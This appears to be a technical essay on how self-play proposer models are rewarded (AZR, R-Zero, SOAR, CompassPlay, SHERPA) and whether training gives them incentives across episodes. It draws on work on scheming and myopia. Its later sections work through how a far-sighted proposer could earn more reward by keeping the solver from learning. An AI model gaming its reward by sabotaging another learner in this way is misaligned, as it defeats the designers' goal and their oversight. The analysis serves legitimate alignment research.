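# Proposer rewards based on a solver's learning, and incentives that reach across training episodes

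## Proposers, solvers and training episodes

Self-play trains an AI system on material it generates itself. The best-known examples are game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which improved by playing against themselves. Language-model researchers have adapted the idea to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. A proposer model writes problems, a solver model attempts them, and both learn from the results. This is attractive because nobody has to write the problems by hand. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from one trivial program and raised a small coding model's average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4.

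Rewarding the solver is simple, since it gets reward only for correct answers, but rewarding the proposer is harder. A good problem is one the solver learns from, so some designers tie the proposer's reward to the solver's learning. The proposer is then rewarded for changing the solver, and those changes affect the rewards the proposer can get later. Training might therefore give the proposer a reason to choose problems now for the sake of much later rewards. Whether it does depends on details of the training loop that terms like "round" and "episode" tend to obscure.

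### One round of self-play

In the simplest kind of task in *Absolute Zero*, the proposer receives a few earlier problems and an instruction to write something different, then produces a short Python program and an input for it. A Python interpreter runs the program. If the program crashes, calls a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs, the problem is invalid. Otherwise, the interpreter's output becomes the correct answer. The solver then receives the program and the input and predicts the output, and the interpreter marks its attempts. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate. The training code turns these marks into a reward for each answer and each problem. It uses the rewards to adjust the models' parameters, the numbers that determine how they behave, so the next round starts with a slightly different proposer and solver.

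In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe essentially the same cycle and treat the filter on invalid problems as a separate component. They note that the "proposer" and "solver" are commonly one model with two different prompts. When the two roles share parameters, training on the solver's answers also changes the proposer. *PopuLoRA* (2026) uses separate populations of "teachers" (proposers) and "students" (solvers). It periodically replaces the lowest-ranked members of each population with offspring of the highest-ranked. This slower process, which selects among models over many rounds of ordinary training, is an outer loop.

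### How an update credits an action

Most of these systems learn by some form of policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, boils the method down to one line:

change in parameters ∝ (how good the outcome was) × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

The model takes an action, the training code scores it, and the update makes that action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. For a language model, the action can be a whole piece of text. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating it this way because the reward arrives only once the text is complete. So when a proposer writes a problem, the whole problem counts as one action.

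Everything turns on what goes into the score. In general it is a sum of rewards over time,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0 every term after the first vanishes, and the update credits an action with its immediate reward only. Confusingly, language-model training usually sets γ = 1, which looks like the opposite choice. But as Lambert explains, the unit there is the completed text. The sum runs over the tokens (word fragments) of one text and stops at the end of it. Reward from the next round never enters the sum at all, so from one round to the next the effect is the same as γ = 0.

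Learning from raw scores is noisy, so the training code subtracts a baseline, which estimates what a typical action would have earned. The leave-one-out baseline for a sample is the average score of the other samples that the model drew at the same time for the same prompt. Suppose a proposer writes four problems that earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The baseline for the first problem is the average of the other three scores, about 0.37, so its adjusted score is about 0.53. The last problem's adjusted score is about −0.53, and the middle two get zero.

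Suppose an earlier round had left the solver in a state where each of these problems earns 0.05 more. All four rewards and all four baselines rise by the same amount, so each reward's difference from its baseline stays the same, and the update does not reflect the earlier choice that produced the better state. An older alternative, which Ahmadian and colleagues also describe, uses the average of all rewards so far in training as the baseline. With that baseline, even the weaker problems in a good round can get some reinforcement. *Absolute Zero* computes its baselines within the current batch, separately for each role and type of task, so it too compares problems from the same point in training.

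Later consequences could in principle also affect the proposer's training when one model plays both roles, because its parameters then determine both the problems and the solver that the reward depends on. An optimizer that accounted for both effects would look for parameters that produce high-reward problems and also make the solver behave in ways that raise the proposer's reward. The usual implementation ignores the second effect by treating the reward as a constant in the update, however it was produced. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), which trains language models with a leave-one-out baseline, states this convention for both rewards and baselines.

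### Where an episode ends

Textbook reinforcement learning divides experience into episodes with a start and an end, and adds up the reward within each one. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two meanings of "episode".

The intuitive episode is the natural-looking unit the designers picked, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize. If training runs from January to the start of July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens later can influence an update, and it may be much shorter. Carlsmith has in mind a causal test, under which a consequence falls inside the incentivized episode if it first happens and then influences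 an update to the model.

Carlsmith illustrates how the two can differ with an agent that faces the same choice every day. It can take 1 point for itself, or pass up the point and give 10 points to the agent that acts the next day. The designers treat each day as one episode. Generous agents end up with more points over the whole run, but Carlsmith's understanding is that plain policy gradients still teach the agent to take the point. Each update depends only on the points an action earns that same day, so the policy that gave the next day its 10 extra points gets no credit for them.

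He says he is unsure what happens when an agent can't tell whether a gift is waiting. Such an agent will sometimes get far more than it expected, and the surprise will reinforce whatever it did that day. Generous agents find gifts waiting more often, so perhaps generosity gets the larger boost.

Under the plain algorithm, the gift doesn't favour generosity on average. Suppose an agent is generous with probability 0.9, with one parameter controlling the odds, and the gift arrives whatever the agent does today. The gift reinforces generosity nine times in ten and selfishness one time in ten, but the gradient pushes harder for the rarer action, by 0.9 towards selfishness compared with 0.1 towards generosity. The two effects cancel on average, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Lambert gives the general rule that subtracting any amount that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected update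 unchanged. The gift still adds noise, which can matter in a short run. A leave-one-out baseline removes this noise if all the samples it compares received the same gift.

Q-learning, by contrast, sometimes learns the generous choice even with γ = 0, because its running estimate of what each action has earned mixes good days with bad ones. Outer loops can also create incentives across episodes. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, after which the designers keep whichever did best in the final game. If sacrificing early games helped an agent win the last one, this selection would favour doing so. He adds that this pressure may be much weaker than that of the ordinary updates.

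The incentivized episode marks how far the direct pressure of training reaches, but it does not limit what a model may end up pursuing. A model rewarded for the gold coins it gets over ten minutes could learn to pursue gold coins over all time, and training would not correct this until the longer-term goal led it to collect fewer coins within the ten minutes.

### Myopia by the step and by the episode

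AI safety researchers call a system myopic if it acts only for near-term reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "time-limited myopic" for agents that give later reward no weight. Its example, which is close to the proposer's situation, is a system that imitates a person and can also give that person plans to follow. A myopic imitator would never give the person a simple plan just because someone carrying it out would be easier to imitate afterwards.

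Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* distinguishes per-step myopia from per-episode myopia. In his proposal, one model predicts what a human will conclude about a question, and a second model earns reward for producing arguments that move the prediction. If the second model plans ahead, it can release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. A per-step myopic model acts only for the reward of the current step, so it would reveal all its information at once. A per-episode myopic model may plan across the steps of one exchange, but it ignores its effect on other exchanges.

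Hubinger suspects that per-step myopia is considerably easier to enforce than per-episode myopia. For per-step myopia, an inspector only has to find out whether the model does any multi-step planning. Per-episode myopia allows planning within an episode, so the inspector has to work out whether the planning extends past the end of the episode. Hubinger hadn't tried these inspection methods, but the judgement is plausible, and it matters for any proposer whose reward arrives only after the solver has changed.

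### Incentives present, revealed and pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. Their running example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Similarly, a proposer's problems change the solver that will face its next problems. Krueger and colleagues stress that such changes aren't bad in themselves. In self-play, changing the solver is the proposer's purpose.

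Their vocabulary separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually does the thing.

The recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some users are easier to predict than others. A myopic algorithm can hide this incentive because its updates don't take into account the recommender's effect on its audience. An outer loop that compares recommenders over a longer period can reveal the incentive again. Even then, the recommender may not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles repel which users.

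A learner's good behaviour is weak evidence about its incentives, because it may lack the capacity or training time to exploit them. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tiny test environments, so that a learner should have no trouble pursuing any incentive that its training reveals. They also point out that hiding the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit that behaviour, which can still occur by accident.

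### What "only this round" could mean

A reward for the solver's learning must be measured after at least one update to the solver, because there is no learning to measure until the solver has trained on a problem. Suppose a solver gets 40% of a fixed set of reference problems right. The proposer writes a problem, the solver trains on it, and the solver then gets 46% on a second test. The proposer earns 6 points. To earn them, it had to choose a problem for its effect on the solver's future parameters. A myopic proposer could still do this, because all of the reward belongs to the current round.

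"The proposer acts only for this round" is therefore ambiguous. It might mean that nothing after the solver's next update can affect the proposer's reward, or that even the update itself cannot. Published systems include both kinds. *GASP* (2026) describes SOAR, a system by Sundaram and colleagues whose teacher is rewarded for the student's measured improvement on a set of hard mathematics problems, which requires repeated training and testing inside the loop. Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* similarly, as the improvement to expect after training on the problem, but they compute it from the solver's current solve rate, so it is a forecast. Carlsmith's causal test deliberately excludes predictions, so by that test the *Absolute Zero* proposer's incentivized episode can end before the solver changes, while the SOAR teacher's must include at least one round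 of student training.

A reader's comment under Carlsmith's online version suggests that an episode covers everything on a causal path from the action to its reward. The updated solver is on that path if the proposer is rewarded for the solver's measured improvement, but not if it is rewarded for the solver's present solve rate.

Crossing one update still leaves open what happens after it. Give the same proposer a choice between two problems. The first would raise the solver's score by 6 points now and leave room for a gain of only 2 in the next round. The second would raise it by 4 now and set up a gain of 8. A proposer that acts for the current reward picks the first. One that picks the second for the sake of those 8 points is steering, in the sense of choosing tasks for their effect on the solver in order to raise its own later reward. (In this example steering happens to be good for the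 solver, which need not be the case.)

A proposer's reward may depend on the solver's next update, and training may also lead the proposer to act for rewards in later rounds. Either can happen without the other. SOAR's teacher is rewarded for an update but could still be indifferent to everything after it. A proposer rewarded only for the present solve rate earns nothing for any update, but an outer loop that ranks proposers over many rounds could still favour those whose early problems made later rewards easier to get.

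## What the proposer's reward measures, and when

Any reward for a proposer requires measuring the solver, and published systems do this at different points in the loop. Most test the solver before it has trained on the proposed problem. One trains a copy of the solver, then tests the copy, and another calculates what a small training step would do without taking it. The timing determines which of the proposer's effects on the solver can count toward the proposer's reward.

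### Rewards for difficulty

The oldest of these designs has no language model in it. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had two learners, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling one agent in a simulated world. Alice acts first, perhaps by opening a door and switching on a light, and then hands over. Bob has to undo what Alice did or, in worlds that can reset, repeat it. If Alice used t_A steps and Bob used t_B, the rewards are

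Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Here γ only scales the rewards to match others in training and is unrelated to the previous section's discount factor. With γ = 1, a task that takes Alice 5 steps and Bob 12 gives Alice a reward of 7 and Bob a reward of −12. Each episode has a step limit, and if Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps left after Alice's turn. With a limit of 30, Alice gets 20 for a 5-step task that Bob fails, but only 10 for a 10-step one. Alice therefore gets the highest reward by proposing the simplest task that Bob can't yet complete.

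Alice and Bob have separate parameters, and the training code updates them after an episode ends, using rewards from that episode only. Neither reward formula includes Bob's improvement. Sukhbaatar and colleagues expected him to improve if the tasks were of the right difficulty. They argued that in small deterministic worlds, if neither player can do better while the other stays fixed, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states, and Alice earns zero.

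Zhao and colleagues cite this reward as a relative of their own. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner or AZR, samples eight solver attempts at each valid problem to get a solve rate s. Then

proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer's reward is 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right on 2 of 8 attempts, and 0.25 for one it gets right on 6 of 8. A proposal that fails the Python checks counts as a formatting error and gets −1. The proposer and solver share one set of parameters, which the code updates only after computing both roles' rewards, so the solver has not trained on a new problem when its attempts determine the reward for it.

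Zhao and colleagues write that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most. Taken literally, the formula peaks at one success in eight, which earns 0.875. Sampling noise changes the picture, though. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward over many sets of eight attempts is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

because with probability (1 − p)⁸ every attempt fails and the reward drops to zero. This average is highest at p ≈ 0.26, where it is about 0.65. A problem with p = 0.05 averages only about 0.29, since all eight attempts usually fail. So in practice the reward favours problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

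Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, aim for a half. R-Zero has two separate models, a "challenger" (the proposer) and a solver, that start as copies of one base model. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and no interpreter can compute the answers. The system instead samples ten answers from the solver and treats the most common one as correct. If p̂ is the share of the ten that match it,

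challenger's reward = 1 − 2 × |p̂ − ½|

A question earns 1 if five answers match, 0.6 if seven match and nothing if ten match. A repetition penalty then lowers the reward by the share of the batch that similar questions take up. For example, a question worth 0.6 in a cluster that fills a quarter of the batch ends up with 0.35.

The solver's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose the solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times and 9 twice. Half the answers agree, so the challenger earns the full reward of 1. If the right answer is 15, the true solve rate is 30%, and training on this question rewards the solver for answering 12. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of the first three iterations and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The majority answer was right for 79% of the first set and 63% of the third. As the questions got harder, p̂ became a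 worse measure of whether the solver could answer them.

R-Zero trains its two models in turn. The challenger trains for five steps while the solver's parameters stay fixed. The updated challenger then writes 8,000 new questions, which are filtered to keep those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps while the challenger stays fixed. It does not train on the questions that earned the challenger its rewards. In AZR, the solver trains on the same problems that determined the proposer's reward. In both systems, the proposer's reward is determined before the solver learns anything from the new problems.

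### What "learnability" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues call their proposer reward a "learnability reward". They compute it from the solver's current solve rate, as a forecast of improvement. AZR never retests the solver after training on a problem to see what changed.

The argument linking solve rate to improvement applies only at the extremes. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, no answer did better than any other, so the policy gradient is zero on average. This justifies giving the proposer zero reward at both extremes, but it doesn't determine how the reward should vary in between, where AZR and R-Zero differ. The comparison below applies both formulas to the same solve rates, assuming for R-Zero that the majority answer is correct.

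| Correct attempts | AZR's formula | R-Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

AZR's formula ranks a problem with 2 correct attempts above one with 4, and R-Zero's ranks them in the opposite order. At most one of these orders can reflect how much the solver would improve.

Huang and colleagues do give a fuller justification. They borrow a result about the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the current solver and an optimal one. It is at least

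p̂(1 − p̂) / 2β²

where β is a constant that controls how strongly training holds the solver back from large changes. The numerator is the variance of a right-or-wrong score, which is largest at p̂ = ½. They conclude that questions at that point make the most efficient curriculum.

That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The formula is a lower bound, so a question with a smaller bound could still have the larger divergence. The divergence also measures the whole distance from the solver to the optimum, and one round of training may cover little of it. And a solver can change a lot on one question without getting better at any other.

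*CompassPlay* (2026) makes a more practical complaint, that two problems with the same solve rate can exercise different skills and contribute differently to the abilities the designers want. If a solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts at a geometry problem and 2 of 8 at a puzzle about a contrived string-shuffling program, AZR's formula gives 0.75 to both, even if the designers only care about geometry. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) adapts R-Zero's formula to questions about images and raises a similar objection. It aims to teach a solver to call tools, but a question can confuse the solver even when a tool wouldn't help.

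*CompassPlay* uses the plainer name "difficulty reward" for AZR's formula. The name is accurate because the improvement a problem causes can affect the proposer's reward only later, when the changed solver attempts new problems.

### Measured progress

To reward the proposer for the solver's improvement itself, a system has to train the solver as part of computing the reward. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, a system that does this. The experiments use competition mathematics problems that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, failed to solve in 128 attempts. Training directly on such problems achieves little, because almost no attempt earns any reward. In SOAR, a second copy of the model tries to write easier problems that help the first copy start learning.

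The two copies are the "teacher" (the proposer) and the "student" (the solver). The teacher never sees the hard problems and gets the same prompt at every step, so it has no direct information about the student's current state. It writes an answer to each of its own problems, which nobody checks. One step of the teacher's training goes as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, and the code splits them into four datasets of 64.
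2. The code draws 64 hard problems as reference problems and tests the current student on them.
3. For each dataset, four copies of the student train separately for ten updates, with eight problems in each update. Each copy then takes the same test.
4. The dataset's reward is the copies' average accuracy minus the current student's accuracy. All 64 problems in the dataset receive this one number.
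5. The teacher updates on the four rewards, with a leave-one-out baseline.

In symbols, if θ is the student before training, θ′(X) the student after training on dataset X, and Q the set of reference problems, then

R(X) = accuracy of θ′(X) on Q − accuracy of θ on Q

Suppose the current student solves 1 of the 64 reference problems. After training on the first dataset, the four copies solve 2, 3, 3 and 4, an average of 3. The gain is 2 problems in 64, so the reward is about 0.031. If the other three datasets bring average gains of 1, 1 and 0 problems, their rewards are about 0.016, 0.016 and 0. The baseline for the first dataset is the average of those three, about 0.010. The first dataset's reward is above that, so the update makes all 64 of its problems more likely, including any that may have been useless, because the reward is a single number for the whole dataset.

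Sundaram and colleagues treated the student's training as a black box that takes in a dataset and returns the student's gain. They then updated the teacher with an ordinary policy gradient, using that gain as the reward. This avoided differentiating through all ten student updates, which in principle could have shown how each change to the teacher's parameters would affect the student's final score.

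After each step, the student returns to its previous parameters (the rollback) unless the code triggers a promotion. The code averages the teacher's rewards over the last three steps. When this average passes 0.01, about two thirds of one reference problem in 64, the code picks the dataset with the highest reward. Of the four student copies trained on that dataset, the one with the median score becomes the new current student. In the example, the new student would solve 3 of the 64 reference problems, and later datasets would have to improve on its performance.

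Promotions are rare. Sundaram and colleagues saw at most four in a run, although a run lasted up to 200 teacher steps with 16 trial students in each, or as many as 3,200 in all. Almost all the student training that determined the teacher's rewards was therefore discarded. The few updates that were kept changed the starting point for every later measurement. Earlier datasets can therefore affect later rewards, although the reward for each step doesn't count those later effects.

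When the reward is measured progress, a problem with a wrong answer can also earn reward if training on its dataset helps, which a correctness check would rule out. Sundaram and colleagues had another language model grade the problems that led to the promotions, and it judged only 32.8% of them to have fully correct answers.

For comparison, the same researchers trained other teachers on the student's current solve rate s, with a reward of zero when s = 0 and 1 − s otherwise. They call this the "learnability" objective, though it is the kind of proxy that measured progress is meant to replace.

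Measuring the solver's learning takes a lot of compute. Each SOAR run took 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, even though the model was small by current standards. Sundaram and colleagues say that designers often choose proxy rewards to avoid putting one training loop inside another.

### Estimating progress from gradients

*CompassPlay* describes a method of the same name that estimates the effect of training on a problem without doing the training, which takes less compute. The method starts from a loss, a number that falls as the solver assigns more probability to a correct solution. Let L(θ) be the average loss on the solutions to a set of reference problems when the solver's parameters are θ. The gradient of a loss is the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

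Call the gradient for a proposed task g and the gradient for the reference problems g_ref. A small training step on the task would change θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. The task's value is the resulting fall in the reference loss:

U = L(θ) − L(θ − ηg)

For any small change d in the parameters, L(θ + d) is approximately L(θ) + ⟨g_ref, d⟩. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Substituting −ηg for d gives

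U ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩

with an error that shrinks in proportion to η². Both gradients come from the solver's present parameters, so the code can compute this estimate, discard the gradients and leave the solver as it was.

The inner product has a weakness as a reward, which a solver with just two parameters is enough to show. Let g_ref be (3, 4), which has length 5. Task A has the gradient (0.6, 0.8), of length 1, which points in exactly the same direction. Its inner product with g_ref is 5. Task B has the gradient (10, 0), of length 10, which points partly elsewhere, but its inner product is 30. A proposer that earned the inner product could raise its reward by finding tasks with large gradients, whether or not they were more relevant. *CompassPlay* therefore divides by both lengths:

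reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and it lies between −1 and 1. Task A now earns 1 and task B earns 0.6.

Dividing by the norms discards the size of each task's gradient. For a fixed η, the inner product is therefore the better first-order estimate of how far the reference loss will fall, and by that estimate, task B helps more. If every task instead moved the parameters by the same distance δ, the estimated fall would be δ × ‖g_ref‖ × the cosine. So when all tasks share one reference gradient, the cosine ranks them by estimated progress per unit of parameter movement.

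*CompassPlay* compares the two rewards with only one run each, so its results are modest evidence for the cosine. Over the final quarter of training, the cosine averaged 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the inner product. The inner product had led on mathematics until about step 160.

The coding experiments otherwise keep AZR's training loop, with one model as both proposer and solver. The solver trains only on programming tasks, but the reference problems are 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. These problems never appear in the proposer's prompts. A task can earn the cosine reward only if the solver succeeds on some but not all of eight attempts, so the solve rate still filters tasks.

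The reward evaluates a training step that the solver never takes, towards one verified solution. The solver instead learns by reinforcement from its own attempts at many tasks at once. *CompassPlay* also tests gradients that match the reinforcement objective more closely. These increased the compute for a run from 93 to 161 GPU-hours, and the resulting models scored lower at 93 GPU-hours than those trained with the simpler gradients.

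The gradient method uses much less compute than measuring the solver's progress. *CompassPlay* tested its own version of SOAR, modified to fit a single-model system, in one run. That run took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, while 200 steps with the cosine reward took an average of 95 GPU-hours. The SOAR version also produced only two to four distinct rewards for the 256 problems in each step, whereas the gradient method scores every eligible problem separately.

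A second set of experiments has the models prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Here the proposer and solver are separate models. The proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a related one. The gradient on the original theorem's proof serves as g_ref. The proposer could easily get a high cosine by copying the original, so one version of the reward multiplies the cosine by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording between the two statements. For example, a cosine of 0.8 with an overlap of 0.75 gives a reward of 0.2.

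In all these variants, the gradient-alignment reward is a prediction of the solver's improvement one step ahead. The code computes this reward before the solver changes, so the solver's actual improvement fails Carlsmith's causal test, as it does for difficulty rewards.

### Improvement without an update

A student can also get better without any change to its parameters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SHERPA*, train a teacher that tutors a smaller model on a given problem and so writes no tasks of its own. The teacher first solves the problem privately and then exchanges several messages with the student. Afterwards the student attempts the problem with the conversation still in its context, the text that it reads before answering. The teacher's reward is

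accuracy with the conversation − accuracy without it

If the student succeeds on 3 of 10 attempts unaided and on 7 of 10 after tutoring, the teacher earns 0.4. Before a message reaches the student model, a checker blocks it if it reveals the final answer. Most of the simulated students also prefer a particular teaching style, and a second filter blocks messages that don't fit it.

The reward comes at the end of the conversation, and every accepted message gets credit for it. Training can therefore favour an early message that only helps several turns later. In Hubinger's terms, this is compatible with per-episode myopia but not with per-step myopia. The effect on the student ends with the conversation, because the student's parameters stay fixed and its next conversation starts from an empty context.

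Xu and colleagues note that the teacher cannot change the student's unaided accuracy. Maximizing improvement is therefore the same as maximizing accuracy after tutoring. In SOAR, the two goals differ once the code promotes a student, because the score before training is then that of a student the teacher's own problems helped produce. A teacher could in principle affect its later rewards through that score as well as through the score after training.

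The table compares the systems on these points. "Inside the reward" means the solver's parameters change before the measurement that determines the proposer's reward for that task.

| System | What the reward measures | Solver update inside the reward? | Does that update persist? | Do the roles share weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Bob's extra steps on the task | No | None to keep; Bob's later training persists | No |
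| AZR | Present solve rate | No | None to keep; the solver's later training persists | Yes |
| R-Zero | Agreement among ten answers | No | None to keep; the solver's later training persists | No |
| SOAR | Accuracy gain after ten updates | Yes | Only after promotion; otherwise rollback | No |
| CompassPlay, coding | Cosine with a fixed set of reference problems | No, only an estimate of one | None to keep; the solver's later training persists | Yes |
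| CompassPlay, Lean | Cosine with a known proof, times novelty | No, only an estimate of one | None to keep; the solver's later training persists | No |
| Sherpa | Accuracy gain from a conversation | No, only the context changes | None to keep; the student never trains | No |

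## When a far-sighted proposer would gain by steering the solver

None of these systems credits a task with the rewards of later rounds. Suppose one did, so that the proposer chose the tasks that bring it the most total reward over a whole run, including through each task's effect on the solver in later rounds. Some rewards would lead such a proposer to teach well, but others would give it more total reward if it kept the solver from learning.

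### The solver as the state

Reinforcement learning usually describes a long-run choice problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the chance of each next state after an action, and a reward. *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Narvekar and Stone, 2018) applies this description to teaching. The state is the student's current policy, represented by its weights θ. An action is a task from a fixed list, and the transition is the change in θ from training on that task. The reward is minus the time the student takes to learn the task, and the process ends once the student does well enough on a final target task. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) dates the model to 2017. Narvekar and Stone later showed that a program can learn a teaching policy for it from experience.

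Their curriculum agent is designed to look ahead. Its total reward is the negative of the total training time, so a slow task is worth choosing if it saves more time later. The agent's only job is to choose tasks for their effect on the student's later parameters. This can't conflict with teaching, because the agent can raise its total reward only by getting the student to the target sooner.

A self-play proposer faces the same kind of problem with a different reward. In round t, the solver has parameters θ_t, and the proposer writes tasks x_t and receives reward r_t. Training then updates θ_t to θ_{t+1}.

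Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, come close to saying this about their own system, SEAL. A SEAL model reads a passage and writes its own training data from it (a "self-edit"). The code trains the model on that text, and the reward depends on how well the updated model answers questions about the passage. They point out that the reward also depends on the model's parameters at the time, so the state "must include the policy's parameters", even though the model sees only the passage. They conclude that rewards collected with older parameters go stale, so each self-edit has to come from the current model and be scored with it. But their objective covers only a single self-edit and its reward, so it doesn't credit a self-edit for the state it leads to.

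The omission is easy to locate in the update. Let ∇log π(x_t) be the direction in the proposer's parameters that makes the task x_t more likely. A far-sighted policy gradient multiplies this direction by the discounted sum of rewards from round t onwards, while a one-round policy gradient multiplies it by r_t alone. The one-round version leaves out

(γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …) × ∇log π(x_t)

which is the credit a task would get for the rewards that its effect on the solver makes possible later. In SOAR, r_t already contains the effect of the first update, so only the later effects are missing. *CompassPlay* states its objective in the one-round form, as the expected reward of a single proposed task. Training does move the reference gradient from round to round, but the proposer gets no credit for where it moves.

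### Difficulty rewards and tasks that stay hard

The following example doesn't come from a paper. A proposer can write two families of programs. Family A uses loops that the solver can learn to trace. Family B is too tangled to trace, but its output is always 0 or 1, so the solver guesses. The solver starts with a solve rate s of 0.5 on both families. One round of training on A raises the solve rate on A to 0.9, while training on B changes nothing. The proposer has two rounds and receives a difficulty reward, either AZR's 1 − s or R-Zero's formula, which peaks at s = 0.5.

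| Round 1 | Round 2 | Total under AZR's formula | Total under R-Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| A | B | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 + 1 = 2.0 |
| B | A | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 + 1 = 2.0 |
| B | B | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 + 1 = 2.0 |

A proposer that adds up its rewards will choose two rounds on family B over two on family A, even though the solver learns nothing from B. Over 100 rounds, the gap under AZR's formula widens to a total reward of 50 for B and 10.4 for A.

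The mixed schedules are a reason for some caution, since they give the proposer as much reward as B alone. The proposer loses reward by returning to a family the solver has learned, so with an endless supply of new, half-solved families, a far-sighted proposer could teach the solver one after another without losing any reward.

That escape depends on skills staying separate, but designers hope that skills transfer. Suppose that learning A also raises the solver's success rate on B to 0.6. Under AZR's formula, the proposer then gets 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for A followed by B, but still gets 1.0 for B followed by A. The more widely a lesson transfers, the more later reward a proposer loses if it is rewarded for the solver's failures. It would therefore put off the useful tasks until the last round, when there are no later rewards to reduce.

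The same numbers show how much of this one-round training misses. Return to the version without transfer and let the proposer choose A with probability q in each round. It loses 0.4 only when it picks A twice, so under AZR's formula its expected total is

1 − 0.4q²

and the slope with respect to q is −0.8q. One-round training finds half of that slope. In round 1 both families pay 0.5, so nothing pushes the proposer either way. In round 2 there is a probability q that the solver has already learned A, in which case A pays 0.4 less than B, and this gives a push of −0.4q. The other −0.4q is the omitted term, the blame that the first round's choice would get for lowering the second round's reward.

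So one-round training also drifts towards B because A has become easy and B hasn't, though the drift is weaker. A proposer that ends up writing unteachable tasks may just be following the present reward. To detect steering, an experimenter would have to check whether the proposer avoids A while A still yields as much reward as B.

The exact formula for the difficulty reward matters little here. The example has the same outcome under R-Zero's formula and AZR's, though the choice affects training results somewhat. When Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) put R-Zero's formula into AZR's training loop in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The outcome is also the same for the system in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), where one role plants bugs in real software and the other repairs them. If the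 solver fixes a bug on a share s of its attempts, with s strictly between 0 and 1, the role that planted the bug earns 1 − (1 + α)s for a constant α, while the solver's expected reward is 2s − 1. Two rounds on B then earn the bug-planting role 0.4 × (1 + α) more than two rounds on A.

That paper argues that the proposer has a dominant strategy, so designers should avoid running enough self-play for the model to find it. It suggests basing the challenges on large amounts of real code and keeping the proposer close to its initial, instruction-following behaviour. This approach relies on the proposer remaining a fairly weak optimizer.

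### Progress rewards and when they cancel

Paying for measured progress removes the conflict in its simplest form. Let p_t be the solver's accuracy on a fixed set of reference problems at the start of round t. Suppose the solver keeps every update, and the proposer earns r_t = p_{t+1} − p_t, with losses counted as negative. Over T rounds the rewards add up to

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}) = p_T − p₀

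Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to final accuracy minus initial accuracy. A proposer that made the solver forget something to teach it again would lose in one round exactly what it gained in the other. Looking ahead still changes which tasks the proposer picks. In the first section's example, the steering proposer earns 12 points in total and the myopic one earns 8, and each proposer's total equals its solver's improvement.

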